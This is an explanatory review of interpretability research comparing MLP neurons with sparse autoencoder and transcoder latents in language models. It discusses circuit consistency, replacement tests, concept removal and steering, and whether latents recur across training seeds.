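In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) checked circuits for consistency and specificity, which faithfulness and completeness don't measure. A circuit is consistent if the same units recur across different examples of a task, and specific if it matters more for that task than for others. They tested six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters.

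For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the 10 per cent of nodes with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit consisted of the nodes that appeared in at least half of the examples. They did this once with MLP neurons as the nodes and once with much larger components, namely whole MLP blocks and attention heads. (An attention head is one of the parallel parts of an attention block.)

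The neurons in the circuit varied greatly from example to example. When Li and Subramani scored units with a form of integrated gradients, the task circuit covered a median of 3.9 per cent of the neurons in an example's own circuit, compared with 88.6 per cent of the large components. With RelP, the figures were 4.5 and 78.4 per cent. The models have about 229,000 to 350,000 neurons, so each example's circuit contained tens of thousands, of which around a thousand were also in the task circuit.

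Ablating these few shared neurons still lowered accuracy more than ablating a random set of the same size, on average by about half of the original accuracy. The neurons were also specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own neuron circuit lowered accuracy on that task by 27 to 29 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did, while the difference for large components was 0.7 to 5.4 points. The main exception was a task about choosing between two names in a sentence, where ablating the task's neuron circuit had no effect on accuracy.

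Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B. The latents were only slightly more consistent than neurons and mattered about as much for each task. They were also about as specific, with a gap of 28.3 per cent of the original accuracy, against 29.7 per cent for neurons. This supports the finding that neurons and latents make similarly good circuits, though Li and Subramani regard the evidence from one model as preliminary.

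The choice of attribution method matters much more. For the same task, the neuron circuits from integrated gradients and RelP had an average Jaccard index of 0.16. This index is the number of neurons the two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. At 0.16, two circuits of 1,000 neurons each share about 276. Yet the two methods' circuits were about equally important in the ablation test. Passing such a test therefore shows that a set of neurons matters, but a mostly different set may do equally well.

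These results are consistent with the circuits of 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement. Li and Subramani's circuits for single examples were about 100 times larger, and the lower-ranked nodes in a large circuit are likely to vary more. The model is also less likely to use different neurons each time when the sentences follow a fixed pattern. But the results suggest that the 257 neurons in the Dallas circuit describe how the model answered one question, and that many of them may not help answer a question about another state.

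### Replacing the MLPs

A circuit explains only one behaviour. A more demanding test is to replace the MLPs with a sparse version and check whether the whole model still makes the same predictions on ordinary text. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this with transcoders and with top-k neurons, and distinguished two kinds of success.

The first is reconstruction, or how closely the sparse version reproduces an MLP's output. They measured it as the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared error divided by the variance of the true output. It is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for a method that always predicts the mean.

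The second is replacement, or how closely the predictions of the altered model match those of the original. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\text{KL} = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the original model gives to token $i$ and $q_i$ is the probability from the altered one. If there are only two tokens and the probabilities change from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4), the divergence is 0.09. If they don't change, it is 0.

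Without correction, top-k neurons did badly on both measures, as Ameisen and colleagues had found. In Gemma 3 4B, the fraction of variance unexplained was above 1, so they did worse than predicting the mean would. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that the cause is the extra normalisation step Gemma 3 applies after each MLP. Suppose the output of the top-k neurons has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with the true output. If normalisation gives both vectors a length of 1, the squared error is 2 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.2, while predicting zero would give an error of 1.

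They then added a linear correction to each layer. If $y$ is the output of the top-k neurons, the corrected output is

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{recon}}\,y + b.$$

The matrix starts as the identity, which leaves $y$ unchanged, and training reduces both the reconstruction error and the KL divergence. With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders, though their reconstruction error was still higher. The neurons also had a lower KL divergence in other models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried adding a learned shortcut from the layer's input to its output, which improved the reconstruction but not the predictions.

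They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct has little bearing on the model's behaviour. This is plausible, because squared error weights every part of the output equally, including parts that later layers barely use. But the comparison is uneven, because the correction was trained partly to reduce KL divergence, the measure on which neurons then did better, whereas transcoders are normally trained only to predict the output of one MLP. Giving the transcoders the same extra training would be a fairer test.

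The correction also changes the units, because it multiplies every neuron's output weights by the same learned matrix, and each neuron may then write in a different direction than before. It receives only the combined output of the top-k neurons, so the information about the input still comes from the model's own neurons. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the top-k neurons as detectors than for their original output weights.

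Some transcoders did better than neurons on another measure, the replacement score. It is calculated from an attribution graph, which maps how units influence each other and the output on one prompt. The score is the share of this influence that passes through the units instead of through error nodes. Using all neurons gives a perfect score of 1, because there is no error. On 30 prompts, with between 10 and 100 active units per token, Google's public transcoders for Gemma 3 scored higher than neurons, but transcoders trained with the top-k rule did not.

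The neuron graphs were still useful. In one case, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units in Gemma 3 27B involved in expressions of distress and found a neuron that responds to apologies and also makes words like "apologize" more likely.

### Removing and steering a concept

If a unit represents a concept, switching it off should remove that concept without affecting others. Ye and colleagues tested this with two measures from SAEBench.

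The first is spurious correlation removal, or SCR. Researchers train a classifier on data where two properties, such as profession and gender, go together, so that it partly relies on gender to predict profession. They then set to zero the *K* units that contribute most to the gender signal and test the classifier on balanced data. The score is

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}},$$

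where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy before the ablation, $A_{\text{ablated}}$ the accuracy after it, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a probe trained on the right property.

The second measure, RAVEL, tests whether editing the units can change one fact about an entity, such as Japan's capital, without changing others, such as its continent. The causality score is the share of edits that change the intended fact, and the isolation score is the share of other facts that stay the same. The table gives the results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with *K* = 20 for SCR.

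| Units | SCR | RAVEL causality | RAVEL isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.170 | 0.002 | 0.985 |
| Transcoder latents | 0.104 | 0.010 | 0.940 |
| Raw neurons | 0.041 | 0.012 | 0.952 |
| Top-k neurons (*k* = 10) | 0.045 | 0.009 | 0.943 |

SAE latents have the highest SCR. The gap is similar in Llama 3.1 8B, where latents score 0.219 and raw neurons score 0.048. Neurons from an untrained Llama network score 0.053, so the trained neurons do no better than random ones.

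The gap is modest in practice, though large as a ratio. If the classifier's accuracy is 60 per cent before the ablation and the ideal is 95 per cent, an SCR of 0.170 means an improvement of 6 percentage points, and 0.041 means 1.4 points. The margins of error are also wide, at ±0.191 for the latents in Gemma-2-2B and ±0.094 for the raw neurons. Ye and colleagues call SCR highly unstable because it can range from below 0.1 to above 0.4 depending on *K*.

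Using the same *K* also favours latents. In Gemma-2-2B, about 100 latents are active on a token, so removing 20 can remove a large part of the description. Nearly all of the 9,216 raw neurons are active, so removing 20 removes only about 0.2 per cent of them. The result shows that latents concentrate more of a concept in a few units, as SAE training is meant to achieve. It is weaker evidence that they separate gender from profession more cleanly.

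According to Ye and colleagues, RAVEL gives more stable results, but the results don't help to choose between neurons and latents. Every kind of unit has a causality score of about 0.01 or less, so at least 98 per cent of the edits failed to change the intended fact. A high isolation score means little here, since an edit that does nothing would have a perfect isolation score.

Steering a model means changing its activations to bring a concept into its answers. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that steering Gemma 2 models with SAE latents was not competitive with simpler methods. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Latents were also worse at detecting concepts than the difference in means, a direction found by subtracting the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it.

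These results are evidence against latents being the best available way to control a model's behaviour, but they don't support using neurons instead. The methods that beat the latents were prompts, extra training and directions learned from labelled examples, which usually involve many neurons at once. These methods also require someone to name the concept in advance, which an SAE does not.

### Groups of neurons

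Arora and colleagues acknowledge that even a sparse neuron circuit has too many nodes for a person to interpret easily, and suggest grouping neurons that work together. These groups could be an alternative to both single neurons and latents.

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) proposed a way to find them in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*. They collect the MLP activations in a table $A$, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximate it as

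$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \geq 0.$$

Each column of $Z$ contains one group's neuron weights, most of which the method keeps at zero. Each row of $Y$ records how active one group is on each token. Unlike in the factorisation that Colin and colleagues used for image networks, the neuron weights can be negative, which suits gated MLPs.

Suppose neurons 1 and 2 have activations of 2 and −1 on one token and 4 and −2 on another. A single group with weights 1 and −0.5 describes both tokens, with activities of 2 and 4. An SAE could learn a latent with the same direction, but it would also need to learn an encoder that detects it.

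Shafran and colleagues found that these groups of neurons steered Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 better than SAE latents or the difference in means did. They also found that related concepts share some neurons. This suggests that a neuron can be a useful part of a description even if it has no clear meaning alone. But the groups, like latents, are fitted to data, and a researcher has to choose how many to look for.

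Shabalin and Piotrowski describe a case where a latent and a group of neurons are nearly equivalent. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it uses three polysemantic neurons in one layer and no neuron dedicated to red. Some transcoder latents in that layer combine two to four neurons and respond only to red. On the tokens that activate such a latent, the activations of one of its neurons form a cluster separate from that neuron's unrelated uses.

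## Matching latents to neurons and to latents from a second training run

Neurons and latents get similar scores on several tests. This could be because the latents are near-copies of the model's neurons, or because they are different units that happen to be about as useful. To find out which, researchers have compared latents directly with neurons and with the latents of a second dictionary trained on the same activations.

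### Correlated activations

The simplest comparison is to run the model on text and correlate each latent's activations with those of every neuron. Templeton and colleagues did this for their SAE with about a million latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. For 82 per cent of the latents, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3. Each of the other 18 per cent must have at least one neuron above that threshold, but the figure doesn't show how far above.

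A neuron and a latent can be closely related even when their correlation is only 0.3. Suppose a neuron fires on 10 per cent of tokens, and a latent fires on a tenth of those tokens and nowhere else, both with an activation of 1. The latent never fires without the neuron, yet their correlation is only 0.30, because the neuron usually fires without the latent. If a dictionary divided a polysemantic neuron neatly into ten such latents, each would correlate only weakly with the neuron.

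The SAE's location in the residual stream also makes close matches less likely, since some of its latents may reflect attention blocks or several MLPs at once.

### Similar weights

Ye and colleagues compared weights instead of activations, using a transcoder for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. For each of the 16,384 latents, they found the neuron whose output weights had the highest cosine similarity with the latent's decoder vector. In a sample of pairs they inspected by hand, units with more similar vectors tended to respond to more similar texts. On this basis, they called a pair aligned if its cosine similarity was above 0.9 and unaligned if it was below 0.3.

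Only 527 latents (3.2 per cent) had an aligned neuron, while 10,835 (66 per cent) had no neuron above 0.3. Of the layer's 9,216 neurons, 5.7 per cent had an aligned latent and 41 per cent had no latent above 0.3. The similar benchmark scores of neurons and latents in this layer therefore don't come from their being the same units.

Some of the unaligned latents were meaningful. Ye and colleagues rated them by hand and classed 28 per cent as conceptual, compared with 32 per cent of the aligned pairs and 16 per cent of the unaligned neurons. To explain the mismatch, they suggest that the transcoder may have broken the neurons' contributions into simpler parts or introduced units that the MLP doesn't have. They acknowledge that they can't tell which from their analysis.

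Their method may also miss some matches because it uses the signed cosine, so a latent that copies the negative side of a gated neuron would have a cosine near −1 and count as unaligned. The lower threshold is also far above chance. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within 0.04 of zero, and the best of 9,216 random directions would reach only about 0.09. A latent whose best cosine is 0.25 counts as unaligned but still resembles its nearest neuron much more than a random direction would.

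### Neuron-aligned latents

Shabalin and Piotrowski compare both sides of each unit. They call a transcoder latent a "neuron feature", or neuron-aligned latent, if it meets two conditions for the same neuron:

- its encoder vector has a high cosine similarity with one of the neuron's two effective encoders (the sum or the difference of its up and gate weights);
- its decoder vector has a high cosine similarity with the neuron's output weights, with the matching sign.

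They set the cutoff at 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. In most of the transcoders they examined, the latents that meet both conditions form a separate cluster, so the cutoff is not entirely arbitrary.

Two units can write nearly the same direction in response to different inputs, and comparing only their decoder vectors does not reveal this. Shabalin and Piotrowski took latents whose decoder vectors had a cosine of at least 0.8 with a neuron's output weights, and tested how well the neuron's activation predicted when the latent fired. The median AUC was 0.998 when the encoder cosine was also above 0.85, but only about 0.61 when it was between 0.3 and 0.5.

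They counted neuron-aligned latents in 13 public transcoders. The table shows results for seven of the transcoders, with a cutoff of 0.7 and averages over the first or second half of each model's layers.

| Model | Share of latents, later half | Share of activations, earlier half | Share of activations, later half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.6% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
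| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.2% | 10% | 25% |

Neuron-aligned latents are a minority of every dictionary, but they fire much more often than the others. In Gemma 3 4B, they make up 7.2 per cent of the latents and produce 53 per cent of the activations, so on average they each fire about 15 times as often as the other latents.

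Shabalin and Piotrowski's main result is that these latents account for over half of all activations in late layers. Averaged over the later half of the layers, with a cutoff of 0.7, the share exceeds half in 7 of the 13 transcoders and ranges from 14 to 59 per cent across all 13. At a single layer two-thirds of the way through each model, with a cutoff of 0.6, it exceeds half in 11 of the 14 dictionaries they list. In the earlier half of the layers, the share ranges from 10 to 46 per cent, and it is close to zero in the first few layers of Gemma 3 4B.

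### Why the counts differ

In both weight comparisons, most latents are not near-copies of neurons. The comparisons seem to conflict mainly because Ye and colleagues count latents, giving each equal weight however rarely it fires, while Shabalin and Piotrowski emphasise activations. Someone reading a late-layer circuit will see neuron-aligned latents far more often than their share of the dictionary suggests.

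The choice of threshold explains only some of the remaining difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared decoder vectors alone, as Ye and colleagues did, with a cutoff of 0.9. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder with 32,000 latents had a match for 56 per cent of the neurons, compared with 5.7 per cent in Gemma-2-2B.

That comparison ignored the sign of the cosine. It also used a different model, a wider transcoder with a different training method, and a layer two-thirds of the way through the model instead of halfway. Neither study tests these differences one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

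With a cutoff of 0.7 on the decoder side, the share of neurons with at least one matching latent rises with dictionary size, from 78 per cent at 32,000 latents to 93 per cent at 256,000, and then stops rising. Because the largest dictionary has about 100 latents for every neuron, most neurons can have a matching latent even though most latents have no matching neuron.

### The seed test

SAE training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. If SAEs recover a unique set of units from the model, both runs should find that set.

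The latents of an SAE are in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair the latents from one run with those from the other. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine. Suppose latent 1 in the first run has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with latents X and Y in the second, and latent 2 has cosines of 0.85 and 0.1. Pairing latent 1 with X leaves latent 2 with Y, for a total of 1.0. The algorithm pairs latent 1 with Y and latent 2 with X instead, for a total of 1.65.

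They matched the latents once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. A latent counts as shared if it has the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent of them. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30 per cent. The proportion of latents found in only one SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained, and was still about 35 per cent with nine SAEs for the Pythia model.

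The overlap rose with training time and fell as the dictionary grew. It was also higher for ReLU SAEs with the sparsity penalty than for top-k SAEs, which are now more common.

Some unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automated test. The latent matched to it in the second run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words. A single SAE can therefore miss units that people would find meaningful. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activation space but does not give a complete list of the units that a model uses.

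### Which transcoder latents recur

Shabalin and Piotrowski applied a similar test to pairs of transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The transcoders used the top-k rule with 64 active latents, and the two in each pair differed only in their random seed. A latent counted as shared if the other run had a latent whose encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own.

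| Latents in the dictionary | Shared with second run | Neuron-aligned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

In the smallest dictionary, 78 per cent of the shared latents are neuron-aligned. About 94 per cent of the neuron-aligned latents recur in the second run, compared with about 9 per cent of the others. The original neurons are the same in both runs, which may be why training produces the same neuron-aligned latents from different starting weights.

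Shabalin and Piotrowski stress that a million latents yield only 22,000 shared ones, not many more than the layer's 20,480 neurons, counting each sign separately. They therefore don't expect much from larger dictionaries. However, the number of shared latents that are not neuron-aligned rises from 2,200 in the smallest dictionary to 11,500 in the largest. This rise accounts for about three-quarters of the increase in shared latents, so larger dictionaries do seem to capture some recurring structure beyond single neurons.

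The result also depends on how researchers train the transcoder. In a pair of JumpReLU transcoders with 262,000 latents, about 67,000 latents recurred but only 13,000 were neuron-aligned, so at least 54,000 recurring latents have no close match among the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski report this result but leave its explanation to future work. Their general claim that only neuron-aligned latents recur therefore holds, at best, for top-k dictionaries.

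Latents with similar decoder weights in two training runs may not have similar effects on the model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of the image model DINOv2, recommends reporting both the number of matched pairs with a high decoder cosine and the number that pass a test of their effect on the output.

### The Jacobian comparison

A transcoder learns to reproduce an MLP's outputs, but it may not respond to small changes in the input the way the MLP does. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this with the Jacobian, the matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which output coordinate *i* changes as input coordinate *j* changes.

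Take a ReLU neuron with input weights (1, −1) and output weights (0.5, 2). When it is active, it contributes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

to the MLP's Jacobian. If the first input coordinate rises by 0.1, the neuron's contribution to the output rises by (0.05, 0.2). An active transcoder latent contributes the product of its decoder and encoder vectors in the same way, and the sum of these products is the transcoder's Jacobian.

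Shabalin and Piotrowski compare two Jacobians by treating each matrix as one long vector and taking the cosine similarity. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with one of Google's public transcoders, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's is about 0.3. It is also about 0.3 when only the neuron-aligned latents are used, but about 0.05 with only the remaining latents. The late layers of the other Gemma 3 transcoders show a similar pattern, except for the last few layers, where the remaining latents have a higher similarity for unknown reasons.

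This suggests that the other latents add almost nothing to how well the transcoder matches the MLP's local behaviour. But the comparison favours neuron-aligned latents, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from neurons. A latent with nearly the same weights as an active neuron will almost certainly resemble one of those contributions.

An alignment of 0.3 is also low for the transcoder as a whole. Even after the best possible rescaling, a Jacobian with this alignment accounts for only 9 per cent of the squared size of the MLP's Jacobian. Keeping the same number of the MLP's strongest neurons instead gives an alignment 0.1 to 0.2 higher in late layers. So the neuron-aligned latents reproduce the slopes better than the other latents do, but not very well.

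The test is only first-order, meaning it compares slopes at one point. A set of latents could give nearly the right output for each input but have the wrong slopes, just as a staircase with tiny steps stays close to a smooth ramp although each step is flat. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they did not test how well transcoders predict the effects of larger interventions.

### Distance from the starting weights

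If training barely changed a latent, its direction would mostly reflect the random starting weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the starting and trained encoder vectors of top-k transcoders with 262,000 latents. For neuron-aligned latents, the median cosine between the starting and trained vectors was close to zero, as it would be for unrelated directions. For the other latents, the median was 0.48, and many had a cosine above 0.8.

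This helps explain the seed test, since latents that keep much of a random starting direction will differ between runs. But a cosine of 0.48 corresponds to an angle of 61 degrees, so the typical unaligned latent turned a long way. In a JumpReLU transcoder with starting weights of the same size, most of the latents that still fired had turned substantially, whether or not they were neuron-aligned.

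Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders whose encoder vectors started at the neurons' effective encoders, with a little noise added. In a dictionary with 256,000 latents, 92 per cent ended with an encoder cosine above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11 per cent after a random start. Training reached the same loss as from a random start, but faster. The loss therefore doesn't determine how closely the encoders follow the neurons, and the share of neuron-aligned latents may partly reflect how the encoders were initialized.

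### Whether the other latents are artefacts

In top-k transcoders, most latents that are not neuron-aligned do not reappear in a second training run, stay closer to their starting weights and contribute little to the Jacobian. In the replacement test, corrected top-k neurons also preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did. These results suggest that many of the latents that are not neuron-aligned may be artefacts of training, though not necessarily all.

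This inference can fail because two SAEs can represent the same structure with different latents. Suppose a model represents a property as a circle in a plane. One SAE has decoder vectors in that plane at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another has them at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each set can reconstruct every point in the plane without negative activations, but the closest vectors from the two sets have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so all six latents would count as unshared in the seed test.

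Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found signs of this in GPT-2. They trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on the residual stream and searched for each latent's decoder vector in the other 95 runs, again with a cutoff of 0.7. About 52 per cent of the latents recurred in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and about 10 per cent recurred in at most 5 per cent. Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents.

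The decoder vectors of the unstable latents differed between runs, but they were concentrated in a similar part of the space each time, so the latents were not random. This part is large, with an effective dimension of about 60 per cent of the whole space, so finding it in every run is weaker evidence than finding a single plane in every run would be.

To test whether the explanation could work, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 directions in nearly every run. A latent for one of the 20 directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the data contained all 20. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way.

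They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of those latents recurred, although many had descriptions that scored well on an automated test. Recurrence is therefore useful evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned, but a latent that does not recur may still reflect part of a shared structure.

Weight matching looks for copies of single neurons, so it can also miss a computation that a network has learned. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained small gated "student" MLPs to imitate an MLP from Gemma 3 4B. A student with as many neurons as the original closely matched only 73 per cent of the original's neurons. A student with an eighth as many matched fewer than 1 per cent, yet it explained 85 per cent of the variance in the original's output.

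Many latents are related to neurons without being copies of one. In Google's public transcoder for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, when a latent fired, the neuron closest to its encoder was among the layer's 128 strongest neurons 63 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent by chance. Too few of the transcoder's latents are neuron-aligned to account for most of this difference.

A case study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B is harder to interpret. Earlier work had traced addition to 28 neurons in one layer, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 latents in a public transcoder that write to the same part of the space. The decoder vectors of 63 of these latents closely match the neurons' output weights. The other 24 are less aligned, and removing only these had no noticeable effect, so Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that they are artefacts.

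However, removing the 63 latents lowered the model's accuracy from 94.3 to 75.2 per cent, while removing all 87 lowered it to 30.6 per cent, so the other 24 do have an effect. They probably carry some of the same information as the 63, which would explain why removing them lowers accuracy only when the 63 are also gone.

The latents that combine several neurons when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red" are also hard to dismiss. One latent's decoder vector has a cosine of 0.73 with the output weights of a neuron that responds to "red" and "transparent". Adding smaller amounts of the output weights of three other neurons, including one for colours in general, raises the cosine to 0.85. Latents for two-word phrases likewise passed a check that single neurons failed.

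Shabalin and Piotrowski are uncertain whether the model represents each of these concepts as a unit. When they traced the same translation of "red" with Google's public transcoder, the circuit contained only latents aligned with the individual neurons involved, and none of the combined "red" latents. The combined latents could be a real part of the computation that one dictionary isolates and another leaves spread over several units, but one example is not enough to establish this.

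They ran no systematic human ratings and focused on transcoders that read from and write to a single layer. Their main results come from dense models, which use every neuron for every token, with between 1 and 27 billion parameters. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their neurons for each token, may behave differently. In a preliminary test on one such model, Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, 15.8 per cent of a transcoder's latents were neuron-aligned, and these latents covered about a quarter of the layer's 131,584 neurons.
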